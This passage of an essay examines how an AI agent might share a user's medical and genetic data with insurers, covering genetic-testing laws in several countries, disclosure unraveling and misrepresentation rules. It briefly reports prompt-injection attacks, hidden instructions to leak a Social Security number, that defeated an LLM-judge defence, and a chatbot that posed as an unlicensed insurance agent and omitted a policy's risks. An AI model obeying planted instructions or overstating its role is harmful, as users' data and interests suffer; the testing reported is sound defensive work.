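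The best reply is that this comparison leaves out most of what matters. D gains more from insurance because D is more likely to become seriously ill, which is not an advantage. Neither group did anything to deserve its risk, which is 11% for D and 1% for A. Risk-based pricing also charges people more for having worse health prospects. Before they knew their groups, all four would have preferred the pool, as the $305 calculation shows. When A leaves after getting good news, A backs out of an arrangement that A would have wanted if the news had been bad. However, nobody signed such an agreement, and the reply is weaker for people who have known since childhood that they were healthy.

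Heras, Pradier and Teira (2024), in *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness*, argue that neither principle can settle which price is fair. They consider any price fair if the buyer and the insurer agree to it, within the law, while equally uncertain about the insured event. This seems to favour sharing data, including bad results, so a member of D who hides a bad result has no claim to the $5,000 premium. But they also leave it to regulators to decide which risk factors insurers may use, so their view is compatible with a ban on genetic pricing. They also support tax-funded social insurance, because they think people who keep losing out will otherwise stop accepting markets.

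Both the law-review article and Heras and colleagues allow for helping D through taxes, and whether D gets that help probably matters more than the choice between the two principles. If the state paid most of D's extra $6,000, disclosure would do D little harm, but if it paid nothing, D would owe the full amount even though a better system of redistribution was possible.

The same data could also make voters less willing to pay for that help. Crooked Timber's *Will big data lift the veil of ignorance?* discusses a book by Iversen and Rehm, who argue that better predictions of people's health threaten social solidarity, partly by changing how people vote on social insurance. Someone who learns they are in A has a reason both to leave the pool and to vote against a tax that would replace it.

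## Genetic testing laws and the right to volunteer a good result

Whether an agent can use a clean genetic test to lower its user's premium depends first on the law. Many countries restrict how insurers may use genetic results. Legislators mostly had bad results in mind, and wanted people who test positive for a harmful variant to be able to buy life insurance. The laws differ widely on what an insurer may do with a good result that an applicant volunteers.

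Barigozzi and Henriet (2011), in *Genetic Information*, distinguish four regimes:

| Regime | What the insurer may demand | A good result that the applicant offers |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | Past results, and a new test | The insurer may use it |
| Disclosure duty | Past results, but no new test | The insurer may use it |
| Consent law | Nothing | The insurer may use it |
| Strict prohibition | Nothing | The insurer must ignore it |

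The user in the opening case, who didn't inherit their mother's BRCA1 variant, can get the lower premium under any of these except strict prohibition. If the user has a sister who did inherit the variant and knows it, the insurer can ask for her result and charge her more where there is no regulation or a disclosure duty. A consent law lets her keep the result private, but the insurer can still draw conclusions when she sends nothing.

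### Australia's 2026 Act

Until 2019, Australian life insurers could ask for the result of any genetic test an applicant had taken. The industry then promised to ask for results only when someone applied for a large policy, such as more than A$200,000 of critical-illness cover or A$500,000 of life cover, according to the Australian Treasury's *Use of genetic testing information by life insurers* (2024).

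A ban replaced that promise on 8 October 2026. The Australian Parliament's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (2026) makes it an offence for a life insurer to solicit or use "protected genetic information" to assess an applicant and then take the assessment into account in its decision. The term covers the results of genetic tests on the applicant and blood relatives, and whether any of them has taken a test or plans to. It doesn't cover the name of a disease that a doctor has diagnosed. So an Australian insurer may ask the user in the opening case whether their mother had breast cancer, but not whether she carries a BRCA1 variant.

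The ban has an exception for volunteered results. It applies if:

- the insured person, a doctor with that person's authority, or an agent acting for that person knowingly gave the result to the insurer;
- the insurer didn't solicit it;
- the insurer obtained written consent from the insured person or their agent, on the regulator's form if there is one; and
- using the result didn't disadvantage the policy's owner, the person whose life it covers or anyone else who would benefit under the contract.

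This exception fits the opening case almost exactly. The Australian Treasury's consultation paper *Ban on the use of adverse genetic testing results in life insurance* (2025) justifies the exception with the example of someone who has a family history of a disease but whose test shows they don't carry the gene. It also mentions people who can show they have a milder variant of a condition.

Australia therefore lets insurers use a genetic result with the applicant's consent, but not to raise the price. The Australian Treasury had worried that applicants would have to judge for themselves whether a result would help them, and this last condition removes much of that danger. Under this law, an agent that sent every genetic result in its user's files would risk little except the user's privacy. The Australian Treasury (2026) describes the exception as covering results that improve the outcome,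 but the Act requires only that they don't make it worse.

An agent may handle protected information without recognising it. The Act's definition of genetic testing includes analysing biomarkers to predict a person's risk of a future disease. The Council of Australian Life Insurers (2026), the industry's trade body, asked the government to delete this part because it could cover routine cholesterol and blood-sugar tests, but Parliament kept it. Regulations can declare that a particular test isn't genetic. Until they do, an insurer might need separate written consent before it could safely use a good cholesterol result.

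The ban also limits which records an insurer could ask an agent for. Soliciting includes asking for a kind of record that contains genetic information. The explanatory memorandum, quoted in the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's report on the bill, gives the example of asking for someone's full medical records when they may include a genetic test. An insurer that invited agents to connect a user's whole patient file would probably be breaking this rule, so it would need a way to exclude genetic results.

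### What the no-disadvantage test leaves out

The last condition protects only people with a stake in the contract, not other applicants. Suppose the four groups in the example differ only in their genetic results, and A, B and C volunteer theirs. Each pays less than they would by staying silent, so the insurer has disadvantaged nobody on those contracts. D stays silent and pays $11,000. The insurer hasn't seen or used D's results, but it charges D exactly what it would if it had. The Act doesn't seem to forbid this.

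Tiller (2025), a public health genomics researcher at Monash University, warned about this in a submission, supported by more than 60 organisations, on the draft law. Tiller describes a future in which most young adults have had their DNA screened and insurers offer discounts for low-risk results. People with high-risk results would then face what Tiller calls an effective penalty, although the discounts would not count as discrimination under the draft.

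Australian insurers had recognised this problem by 1999, when their trade body asked the competition regulator to approve a policy of not offering cheaper-than-standard premiums based on genetic tests. It argued that such offers would indirectly coerce people into taking tests, and that the public feared an "uninsurable genetic underclass". The regulator approved the policy in 2000. By December 2016 the industry's standard no longer included the pledge, and the document didn't explain why. Tiller asked for a similar rule in the new law, but the Act doesn't contain one.

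It does contain a weaker safeguard. The draft defined soliciting as requesting information, and the final version also covers anyone who "incentivises or otherwise induces or encourages" an applicant to provide it. An insurer that advertised a discount for good results would probably be soliciting them, and so could not use the exception. This may work while applicants can learn about discounts only from advertisements, but a developer whose agents had bought policies for thousands of users could work out which results lower the price without any insurer announcing it.

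The Act also doesn't punish soliciting unless the insurer makes a decision about a policy. Tiller had heard of insurers telling brokers that they would consider a client who took a test and could show that they didn't have the family's condition. An insurer that says this but makes no decision still seems to commit no offence. AI agents might receive this response often, since they can make informal enquiries with many insurers before applying to any.

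Tiller would still let applicants use a clear test result to cancel an extra charge for family history, as in the opening case. Tiller objects only to discounts below the standard premium. This approach would protect most of group D from unraveling, because few people have a family history serious enough to affect the price. But it wouldn't prevent unraveling among those who do.

Suppose 1,000 applicants each have a parent with a harmful variant, and half of them inherited it. The fair premium is $9,000 for carriers and the standard $3,000 for the rest. An insurer that knows only the family history charges them all $6,000. If half of each group has taken the test, 250 people can prove they aren't carriers and pay $3,000. The average fair premium for the other 750 is $7,000. If everyone has taken the test, only carriers have no good result to show, and they pay $9,000. The insurer can set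 that price using only family history and past claims. A ban meant to protect people with bad results would not lower these carriers' premiums, even though it kept their results private.

This hasn't happened yet on any visible scale. Australian life insurers made more than 200,000 underwriting decisions in 2022, and only 1,674 involved a genetic test, according to industry figures that the Australian Treasury cites. The test made no difference in about 81% of those cases, helped the applicant in 231, and hurt the applicant in 90. Tiller found that an earlier set of the industry's data was late and incomplete, so the exact numbers may be off. But 231 favourable results among more than 200,000 decisions are far too few to change what anyone else pays.

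One reason for the low number may be that many people don't know they can volunteer a result. Insurers now hesitate to tell them. The Council of Australian Life Insurers thinks prompting a customer for a good result would count as soliciting it, and has asked for an express right to explain the exception. The government's explanatory memorandum suggests that general information is allowed, but the Act doesn't address the point. An agent that knew the law would tell its user about the exception, so people who don't know about it now would start to use it.

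### Consent from a broker or a program

Under the Act, an agent can both hand over the result and sign the consent. The government's explanatory material on the draft listed parents, guardians, people with power of attorney and insurance brokers as possible agents. In its *Comments* (2025), the Australian Human Rights Commission accepts the first three but objects to brokers.

Guardians and people with power of attorney have legal duties to the person they represent and generally may not profit from the role, but a broker earns money from the sale and can sometimes also act for the insurer. The brokers' code of practice binds only those who sign up to it. There is also no standard way to give a broker authority, and probably no witness when it happens, so an insurer can't be sure the client understood what they were agreeing to. The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted Parliament to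 remove brokers from the exception and to define consent as express, full, free and informed, but Parliament did neither.

These objections apply at least as strongly to a shopping agent whose developer takes a cut of each sale. A program isn't a legal person, though, so it probably can't be an "agent" in the Act's sense. A court would more likely treat whatever the program sends as coming from the user. The court would then have to decide whether the user "knowingly gave" a report that their software had found and sent in the background, and nobody has tested this yet.

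A general permission that the user gave when setting up the agent may not be enough. When the draft came out, the government expected consent to be a document separate from the application form, according to Financial Newswire's *Legislation creates exception on life insurer genetic testing*. If insurers follow that approach, the user will at least see one page about genetic results before the insurer uses them. But as long as the law accepts an agent's signature, a developer that employs licensed brokers could have one of them sign for the user.

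The Act doesn't require relatives to consent before a user shares a genetic test result with an insurer. A report showing that the user lacks the family's BRCA1 variant also reveals that someone in the family has it. If the user's sister later applies to the same insurer, the insurer would commit an offence by using that knowledge against her, because a relative's test result also counts as protected information about her.

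### Britain, Canada and the United States

Britain relies on a voluntary code between the government and the insurance industry. Insurers that have signed it don't use predictive genetic results against applicants, except that they may ask about a Huntington's disease test when someone applies for more than £500,000 of life insurance. They may use a favourable result, according to Kidmans Partners' *The ban on genetic test insurance discrimination*, so a British user in the opening case could send the report.

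Today this exception mostly helps people with a family history of a rare disease, but it could soon matter to many more. According to the UK government's *Code on genetic testing and insurance 3 year review 2025*, Britain plans to try out risk scores that combine polygenic indexes with other risk factors, first in a study and later in population-wide testing. About half of people have a better-than-average polygenic score. If insurers may use good scores and must ignore bad ones, the British code would produce the same unraveling as the Australian Act.

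Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 makes it a crime to require a genetic test, or the results of one, as a condition of a contract. It also forbids insurers to collect or use a result without the person's written consent. Unlike the Australian Act, it doesn't limit that consent to results that favor the person. A Canadian agent that sends a file without understanding it could therefore raise its user's premium.

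Insurers may also be able to work around the Canadian law. Tiller cites reports that some have inferred people's genetic status from their medical care, such as unusually early or frequent cancer screening. BC FIPA argues in *Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act has only had a limited impact* that the law has changed life insurers' behaviour less than its supporters hoped. Both Tiller and the Australian Human Rights Commission wanted Australia's Act to expressly cover inferences from medical care, but the final text has no clause on them.

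In the United States, the federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 covers employment and health insurance, as did the bill described in *Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2007* (Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, 2007). Health insurers may not set premiums based on genetic information, good or bad. The Act doesn't apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance, where the rules depend on the state.

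Florida extended its ban to life insurers in 2020, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *State genetic information bans not necessary, life insurance lobbyists say*. The statute forbids them to use genetic test results for any insurance purpose or to vary premiums based on the results, so they cannot offer a discount for a good one. California followed in autumn 2026 with AB 1798. The California Assembly Committee on Insurance's *AB 1798* (2026) describes the bill's April version, which would let life and disability insurers use genetic information and biomarker results only to pay benefits or for treatment. Unless later amendments added an exception before the governor signed the bill, an agent in California could not use the user's BRCA1 report to get better terms.

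The Illinois General Assembly considered the opposite approach in *HB2534* (2025), which would have let life insurers take a genetic result into account only if the applicant volunteered it and it was favourable. The bill went back to the Rules Committee in March 2025.

### France and Germany

Under France's Public Health Code, companies that insure against death or disability may not ask about genetic tests. They must also disregard an applicant's genetic results, even if the applicant sends them or agrees to their use, so an agent for a French user would gain nothing by sending the report in the opening case.

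Germany's Genetic Diagnostics Act, in force since 2010, forbids insurers from demanding, accepting or using genetic test results. But for life, disability and long-term care annuity policies that pay more than €300,000, or more than €30,000 a year, insurers may demand the results of tests the applicant has already taken. A German user with a clean report therefore can't use it when applying for a €250,000 life policy but can for a €350,000 one. A user with a bad result can keep it private only by buying the smaller policy.

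| Place and type of insurance | A good result that the applicant offers | Closest regime |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, life insurance | Usable with written consent if the insurer didn't solicit it | Consent law, one direction only |
| Britain, insurers that signed the code | Usable | Consent law, one direction only |
| Canada | Usable with written consent, but could also count against the applicant | Consent law |
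| US federal law, health insurance | Not usable | Strict prohibition |
| US federal law, life and disability insurance | Not covered | No regulation |
| Florida, life insurance | Not usable | Strict prohibition |
| California, life and disability insurance (April version) | Not usable | Strict prohibition |
| France, death and disability cover | Not usable | Strict prohibition |
| Germany, life insurance up to €300,000 | Not usable | Strict prohibition |
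| Germany, life insurance above €300,000 | Usable, and the insurer may demand it | Disclosure duty |

An agent that works in several countries can't follow one rule for all of them. Sending the same genetic test report would lower the premium in Australia and make no difference in France, and it could raise the premium in Canada if the agent had misread the report.

### Barigozzi and Henriet's ranking

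In Barigozzi and Henriet's model, people don't know their genetic risk at first but can take a test to learn it. The test has medical value because people who learn they are at high risk can take steps to limit the harm. Insurers compete, and Barigozzi and Henriet ask which of the four regimes leaves people best off.

With no regulation, insurers learn everyone's risk and charge accordingly. A consent law leads to the same result through disclosure unraveling, in which people with good results volunteer them and insurers infer that those who stay silent are higher risk. The right to stay silent therefore doesn't help the people it was meant to protect.

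A disclosure duty does at least as well as either of these, because people can choose not to be tested. Someone who doesn't take the test has nothing to disclose and pays an average premium. People will take it only if the medical benefit is worth the risk of a higher premium.

Strict prohibition ranks last. People can still take the test, but those with good results can't prove them to insurers. Insurers therefore offer the kind of policy menu that Rothschild and Stiglitz described, which leaves low-risk people underinsured and doesn't help high-risk people.

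The ranking supports consent laws over bans, but it depends on what people do under a ban, as the four-group example shows. Suppose again that nobody will pay more than 1.5 times what they believe is their fair premium, and that people can learn their group only from a genetic test. Those who haven't taken the test expect average claims of $5,000, so they will pay up to $7,500. Under a ban, insurers sell one policy at one price, and people in A and B who have taken the test don't buy it. Under a consent law, everyone with a good result shows it to insurers.

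| Share of each group tested | Premium for D under a ban | Uninsured under a ban | Premium for tested members of D under a consent law | Uninsured under a consent law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5,158 | 200 | $5,162 | none |
| 50% | $6,000 | 1,000 | $6,200 | none |
| 90% | $7,455 | 1,800 | $11,000 | 400 |
| 100% | $11,000 | 3,000 | $11,000 | none |

When half of the people have taken the test, the ban saves each tested member of D only $200 and leaves 1,000 low-risk people without insurance, which fits Barigozzi and Henriet's ranking. At 90%, the saving is more than $3,500. By then, the consent law has raised the premium for people who report no result above what untested people will pay, so they must take the test or go without cover. Just above 90%, the pool under the ban collapses too, and the ban no longer helps D.

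These figures depend on low-risk people stopping buying insurance as soon as they learn their result. The evidence for that is weak, and Oster and colleagues found no clear sign of it among people who tested negative for Huntington's disease. If A and B keep buying, everyone under the ban pays $5,000 however many people take the test, and the ban becomes the best of the four regimes for anyone who doesn't yet know their group.

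The claim that a consent law is no better than having no law also depends on complete unraveling, which requires nearly everyone with a good result to have it at hand, understand it and send it. The 1,674 tests in Australia suggest that people are far from doing this, so for now a consent law protects those who stay silent. Agents would make both parts of the ranking more realistic. They would send good results that users now keep to themselves, and under a ban they would tell low-risk users that the policy was overpriced.

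A disclosure duty works only if insurers can find out who has taken a test. Someone who buys a DNA kit online and hides a bad result can pass for an untested person, so the duty works like a consent law for anyone willing to lie.

Barigozzi and Henriet's 2008 list of which countries used which regime is out of date, because Germany, Canada, Florida, Australia and California have since passed new laws.

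### How the law affects who takes a test

Governments usually justify these laws on medical grounds. People who fear losing their insurance over a bad result may avoid a test that could save their lives.

The regimes give people different financial reasons to be tested. In the four-group example, suppose everyone pays $5,000 and no one has been tested yet. Under a disclosure duty, the first person to take the test would exchange that premium for an equal chance of $1,000, $3,000, $5,000 or $11,000. The average is still $5,000, so the test brings no financial gain on average, and anyone who dislikes risk would rather not take it. Under a ban, the test is worth $1,000 on average because a person who turns out to be in A or B can decline the policy. Under a consent law it is worth $1,500, as in the earlier example. If half of the people have already taken the test, its value rises to $1,500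 under a ban and $2,400 under a consent law, but remains zero under a disclosure duty.

Bardey, De Donder and Mantilla (2019) tested part of this in *How is the trade-off between adverse selection and discrimination risk affected by genetic testing?* They compared a disclosure duty with a consent law, first in a model and then in an experiment in which participants decided whether to take a test. Under the disclosure duty, participants who took the test faced a higher price if the result was bad. The consent law let them hide a bad result, but this raised the price for those who hadn't taken the test. A larger share took the test under the consent law, as the example would predict.

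The share of participants who preferred the consent law to the other rule didn't steadily rise or fall with the cost of the test. A cheaper test makes it easier to benefit from the right to hide bad news, but it also means that more people hide it, which makes staying untested more expensive. Real genetic tests have become very cheap, so this second effect may become more important. An experiment can't reproduce the fear of learning that one will develop a serious disease.

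Australian surveys differ widely on how often insurance deters people from genetic testing. In research that the Australian Treasury cites, 39% of health practitioners said that patients had delayed genetic tests because of life insurance, and 18% said that patients had declined them. A pilot study that offered DNA screening to young adults later asked 7,642 people who had signed up but not taken part why they hadn't. Only 591 answered, of whom 57% mentioned insurance, and people who felt strongly about insurance may have been more likely to answer. Insurers and actuaries point to other studies in which only 4% to 6% of people gave insurance as their main reason for refusing a test.

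The gap is partly due to wording, since a worry can be common without being anyone's main reason. A youth policy group cited better evidence to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee, from a study of families with bowel cancer. The share of participants who declined testing more than doubled when researchers told them how it could affect their insurance. This suggests that the fear changes behaviour, at least among people at high risk who have just heard about the problem.

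A one-way consent law like Australia's should reduce this fear, because insurers can't use a bad result against the person who has it. But if many people use good results to get a lower price, others may take tests to avoid paying more. Testing would increase, as the government hopes, but some people would be taking tests under the kind of pressure that Australian insurers promised in 2000 not to apply.

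### Premiums and cover so far

Australia's ban has been in force for less than two months, so its effects aren't yet known. The Australian Treasury didn't expect it to cause much adverse selection, because insurers can still ask about diagnosed illnesses and family history. But the Council of Australian Life Insurers (2024) called the long-term effect on premiums uncertain and warned that it could take many years to appear.

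Older bans seem to have done little damage. *The Potential Economic Impact of a Ban*, a 2012 assessment from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, notes that insurers in many European countries couldn't see their clients' genetic results and that no serious harm had become apparent. But few people had such results then, and most concerned rare diseases that insurers could partly detect from family history. The estimates by Azevedo and colleagues suggest that polygenic indexes could make a ban much more costly, so the European experience is weak evidence about the effects of bans over the next twenty years.

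Australian financial advisers told the Senate Economics Legislation Committee that the Act doesn't limit how much cover someone with a bad result can buy, and that existing customers would pay for the extra claims. Germany's €300,000 threshold addresses this by letting insurers see the results of anyone who wants a larger policy. But people with bad results then can't buy large policies at an ordinary price, and people with good results can again use theirs to get a lower one.

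## What the agent must tell an insurer, may tell it and may leave unsaid

Genetic results have special rules, but most of what an agent could send an insurer is ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and blood pressure readings. For this information, the law is mainly meant to stop applicants from misleading insurers about health problems, and applicants are much freer to choose whether to share evidence of good health.

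An agent that can read all of its user's records could keep the truth from an insurer in four ways. The last column of the table gives the rule for people in Britain and Australia who buy insurance for themselves.

| What the agent does | Example | Does it breach the user's duty? |
|---|---|---|
| States a falsehood | Answers no to a question about diabetes, which the user has | Yes, unless the user took reasonable care |
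| Leaves a question unanswered | Skips the question about diabetes | Not by itself in Australia, sometimes in Britain |
| Doesn't volunteer something | Says nothing about a high blood pressure reading that no question covers | No |
| Sends a misleading selection | Sends the lowest of five readings as if it were typical | Yes, unless the user took reasonable care |

### From volunteering bad news to answering questions

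English law once required insurance applicants to disclose, without being asked, everything they knew that would influence a prudent insurer's decision or price. The rule came from the *Marine Insurance Act 1906*, which courts also applied to consumer policies. If applicants left out any such fact, the insurer could cancel the policy from the start and refuse every claim.

The Law Commission's *Consumer Insurance Law* gives the example of a Mrs Lambert, who insured her family's jewellery. The insurer didn't ask about her husband's criminal convictions, and she didn't mention them. When she claimed £311 for lost jewellery, the insurer cancelled the policy. In 1975 the Court of Appeal held that it could, even though someone in her position wouldn't have realised that the convictions mattered.

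The *Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012* ended this duty for British consumers. They now only have to take reasonable care not to make a misrepresentation, so an insurer that wants to know something has to ask. What counts as reasonable care depends partly on how clear and specific the question was. Australia's Insurance Contracts Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) imposes a similar duty. Under that Act, a blank or obviously incomplete answer isn't a misrepresentation by itself, and the Australian Parliament has added that keeping a genetic result private isn't one either. But an agent gains little by skipping questions, since the insurer can refuse to quote.

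An incomplete statement can be a misrepresentation even if it is literally true, according to *Consumer Insurance Act 2012* (2023), a guide by the law firm CMS. The Australian life insurer TAL gives its customers the same warning in *The duty to take reasonable care not to make a misrepresentation*.

Even under the old duty in the 1906 Act, applicants didn't have to disclose a circumstance that "diminishes the risk" unless the insurer asked. Australia has the same exception in the duty of disclosure that still applies to business insurance. The user can therefore usually choose whether to share favourable data.

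In the United States, the rules vary by state. The *California Insurance Code* (California Legislative Information) still requires applicants to volunteer every material fact they know that the insurer has no means of finding out. A fact is material if it would affect the insurer's estimate of the contract's "disadvantages" or the questions it asks, so the duty seems meant for unfavorable facts. It could be a heavy burden for someone whose agent has read twenty years of their medical notes.

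California doesn't require applicants to share their own judgement about the risk, even if the insurer asks. If an agent calculates from the records that its user has an 8% chance of a heart attack, the user could argue that this estimate is a judgement, but the blood tests it is based on are facts.

### What a false answer costs

A British insurer has to show that it would have refused the policy or offered different terms if it had known the truth. Its remedy then depends on the applicant's state of mind. If the mistake was honest and reasonable, the insurer must pay the claim. If the applicant was careless, the insurer can do what it would have done had it been given the right answer. If the applicant lied or didn't care whether the answer was true, the insurer can refuse all claims and usually keep the premiums.

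Suppose a careless answer gets someone in group D the $5,000 premium when the insurer would otherwise have charged $11,000. In Britain, the insurer can reduce the payout in proportion to the missing premium. Australian law lets life insurers make the same reduction, using the formula

reduced cover = S × P ÷ Q

where S is the original cover, P is the premium the customer paid and Q is the premium the insurer would have charged. Cover of $100,000 becomes $100,000 × 5,000 ÷ 11,000, or about $45,455. If an Australian life insurer wouldn't have sold the policy at all, it has three years to cancel it over an honest mistake, but there is no such time limit for fraud.

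In California, even unintentional concealment lets the insurer cancel the policy from the start. In Texas and some other states, the insurer must prove that the applicant meant to deceive it, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference material. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Texas Administrative Code* also requires life policies to become incontestable within two years. *Misrepresentations in Insurance* (2005) adds that in some states a false answer matters only if it concealed a higher risk of loss.

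### When the agent's mistakes become the user's

The Law Commission explains that consumers are responsible for what an intermediary does when it acts for them. New York's statute, *Representations by the insured* (New York State Senate, 2014), covers statements made "by the authority of" the applicant, and the Illinois rule, in *Misrepresentation and False Warranties* (Illinois General Assembly), covers those made "in the insured's behalf". An AI agent's answers would probably also count as the user's own.

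It therefore matters whose agent the software is. The British Act presumes that an intermediary works for the consumer, but treats it as the insurer's agent when it collects information with the insurer's express authority. An insurer's own app inside ChatGPT is probably the insurer's agent. If a user tells the app they have diabetes and it records that they don't, the insurer should bear the loss. If the user's personal agent makes the same mistake while filling in the insurer's form, the user is more likely to bear the loss.

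It is harder to say what the agent must disclose from its own knowledge. The 1906 Act required a human agent to disclose material facts that the agent knew, even if the customer didn't know them. The consumer Acts don't go that far, but both list an agent's involvement among the things a court may consider when deciding whether the customer took reasonable care.

Suppose a doctor noted an irregular heartbeat eight years ago and the user has forgotten it. A user who answers from memory could say the mistake was honest and reasonable, but that is harder to argue if their own software could have found the note in seconds. The agent should therefore search the user's records before it answers and show the user anything that conflicts with what they remember. A user who tells the agent to enter whatever gets the lowest price, and never reads the form, may count as reckless.

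### Five cases

Suppose an insurer asks whether a doctor has ever diagnosed the user with diabetes, and the records show that one has. The agent can answer yes or stop the application, but it can't lawfully answer no, even if the user tells it to. A lie might cut the user's price from $11,000 to $5,000, but insurers often check the application when someone makes a claim, and this one could refuse to pay if it found the lie. The agent can still help by adding evidence that the diabetes is well controlled, or by finding an insurer that charges less for it.

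If the user has a normal heart scan that the insurer hasn't asked about, the user can choose whether to send it, so the agent should ask them. If they send it, the Law Commission says they must take reasonable care that it doesn't mislead. An agent can mislead an insurer by accident, for example by sending a normal cholesterol result without mentioning that the user takes medicine to lower their cholesterol. In the opening case, a negative result from a home DNA test could mislead because a test that looks for only a few BRCA1 variants may not have looked for the mother's.

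Sending only the best of several test results is more tempting, because the result is real. Suppose the user's blood pressure averages 141, with a standard deviation of 8 between readings, and the insurer charges more at 140 or above. The lowest of five readings will be about 132 on average. If the agent sends only that one, the insurer will probably take it as typical and undercharge. The agent could instead send all five readings, send their average, or say that this was the lowest of five. If agents routinely sent only the best reading, insurers would stop trusting single readings, which would hurt people who have had only one test.

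An agent can sometimes share only some of a user's test results without misleading the insurer. A clean BRCA1 report is no evidence about the user's heart, so in Britain or Australia a user can probably send it without mentioning a high cholesterol result that the insurer hasn't asked about. But the agent couldn't attach a note saying that the user's medical tests are all good.

The insurer also learns from the BRCA1 report that the variant runs in the user's family, though not whether the user's sister inherited it. If the user had an identical twin, the report would effectively be the twin's result too. The duties described above are between the user and the insurer and don't protect the sister. The agent could remove relatives' names before sending the report, but it can't hide which variant the laboratory looked for, because the insurer needs that to tell whether the result matters. Before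 agreeing to send the report, the user should know that it reveals information about relatives, and may want to ask the sister.

Finally, suppose the user's watch shows plenty of exercise and a low resting heart rate, and an insurer offers a discount for connecting it. The insurer will also receive next year's data, which may be worse. *Insurance Conversations with a Robot*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, describes a similar choice in car insurance. The firm asked a chatbot to act as a personal insurance agent, and it recommended a policy that tracks mileage, braking and time of day. Its summary listed a likely saving of 20–30% but didn't warn that driving data can also raise the price, as it has for some drivers in Maryland.

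A single disclosure can have consequences later if the policy is renewed every year. A British insurer may ask the customer to confirm or correct earlier answers, and ignoring the request can count as misrepresentation. Someone who volunteered a healthy weight this year may therefore have to report a less healthy one next year.

### Consent to each disclosure

A user who tells an agent to "use my health data to get the best price" hasn't agreed to anything specific. For each record, the user needs to know exactly what the agent will send, to which insurer, for what purpose, and whether once or repeatedly. They also need an estimate of the price with and without the record, and a warning about anything it reveals about relatives. And they should know that they can stop future disclosures but can't undo past ones. Someone in group C will still be under pressure to disclose once A and B have,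 but they will be able to see what they are giving up.

An agent can't safely infer what to disclose from what most people would accept. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 169 Americans everyday situations in which someone shares private information. For each situation, participants judged nine versions of a message that varied in detail and in how clearly they identified the person. Some participants imagined that a human sent the message, and others that an AI agent did.

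In 72% of cases, participants accepted some versions and rejected others. Two people who judged the same situation under the same conditions agreed on only 59% of the versions on average. One person's answers in two different situations matched 64% of the time, so even an agent that relies on its user's past choices would often be wrong.

People were less tolerant of sharing names and other identifying details when an AI agent handled the task, though they weren't significantly less willing to share overall. An insurance application has to identify the applicant, so this may make people warier of using agents for it. Identifying details also mattered when a message was about someone else, as in the sister's case. Participants accepted an estimated 72% of versions that didn't identify the person, but only 15% to 25% of those that fully did, depending on how much they valued privacy. This is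 only indirect evidence about insurance, because the situations were imaginary, mostly involved messages between people, and offered no discount.

Software can enforce some of the user's choices about what an agent discloses. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe a system called GAAP, which controls what a personal agent can send, in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*. The agent's language model writes a plan, but GAAP carries it out. GAAP labels each piece of private data and tracks the labels as the plan copies or combines the data. Before sending an item to an outside service, GAAP checks whether the user has allowed that recipient to have it. If the user hasn't decided, GAAP stops and prompts them. The user can allow the disclosure once or save the decision, which they can revoke later. GAAP also logs which data went to which recipient.

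This protection doesn't depend on the language model behaving well. Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on 20 tasks, including hidden instructions to leak a Social Security number, and GAAP blocked them all. When a second language model judged each action instead, five of the seven attacks succeeded on at least some tasks.

GAAP asked users an average of 1.5 questions per task over 100 tasks, compared with 3.8 when it didn't remember their decisions. On two standard sets of tasks, it cost 2.9 times as much as an unprotected agent and took 188 seconds per task instead of 28. A three-minute wait hardly matters for a policy that may last thirty years. GAAP's success rate was also up to 10% lower.

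| What the user decides | What GAAP can do |
|---|---|
| Which record to send | Enforce it, if the record is a separate item |
| Which insurer gets it | Enforce it |
| Once or repeatedly | Ask again each time, unless the user lets it remember |
| How the insurer uses it | Nothing once the record has gone |
| Whether relatives agree | Nothing, since it asks only the user |

The third row needs care because GAAP attaches a remembered permission to the name of an item. If the item is "resting heart rate", a permission given for today's good reading would seem to cover next year's bad one. For health data, an agent should ask the user each time unless the user has knowingly agreed to monitoring.

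GAAP can also catch some indirect disclosures, where an insurer might learn something from the choice of policy alone. If the agent's plan checks a test result to decide which policy to apply for, GAAP treats the application as revealing the result and asks permission.

But GAAP doesn't check whether the application is honest; it only protects privacy. It would let the agent send only the best of five readings if the user had approved that reading. It might also miss a false answer. If the language model wrongly answers "no" to the question about diabetes, that "no" might not come from any private record, so GAAP would have nothing to check. The user still needs to see the finished application, ideally with each answer next to the record that supports it.

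### Licences and liability

Every American state requires a licence to sell, solicit or negotiate insurance. In a test by the law firm Husch Blackwell, a chatbot readily called itself an insurance agent, recommended a particular company's policy and offered to help with the quote form. As far as the lawyers knew, its developer had no licence. They called the experiment unscientific, and they don't know how regulators would respond.

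Whether an AI agent needs a licence may depend on whether it completes the purchase. In Arizona, giving a buyer advice about a particular policy counts as negotiating only if the adviser also sells insurance or obtains it for buyers. A chatbot that only gives advice might fall outside that definition, while an agent that buys the policy looks much more like a broker. A developer could get a licence or work with a licensed agency, as Insurify does with its own agency.

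Regulators have so far concentrated on insurers. Bolivar reports in *Insurers race into ChatGPT while agent rules stay silent* that 23 states and Washington, D.C. have adopted a model bulletin on how insurers use AI. The bulletin wasn't written for software that works for the customer, but in a J.D. Power study that Bolivar cites, 37% of car and home insurance customers who had used AI to research their cover then changed their policy because of it.

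It is also unclear who pays when an agent gets a medical answer wrong. Suppose an agent misreads a file and answers no to the question about diabetes, and the user approves the form without noticing and later claims $100,000. In Britain, the insurer would have to pay in full if it was reasonable for the user to trust the agent. If it wasn't, the insurer might pay only $45,455. A Californian insurer could cancel the policy and pay nothing, while one in Texas would probably have to pay because nobody meant to deceive it.

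The user could try to recover the loss from the developer, but Husch Blackwell thinks it is unclear what a customer could do if an AI system recommended too little cover, and a false answer on a form raises the same problem. The user would first have to prove that the software made the mistake. GAAP's log might not help, because it records the private data that the agent sent, and a mistaken "no" may not contain any private data. The agent would need to keep a separate record of every answer it gave and the source of each answer.

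## What loyalty to the user can mean

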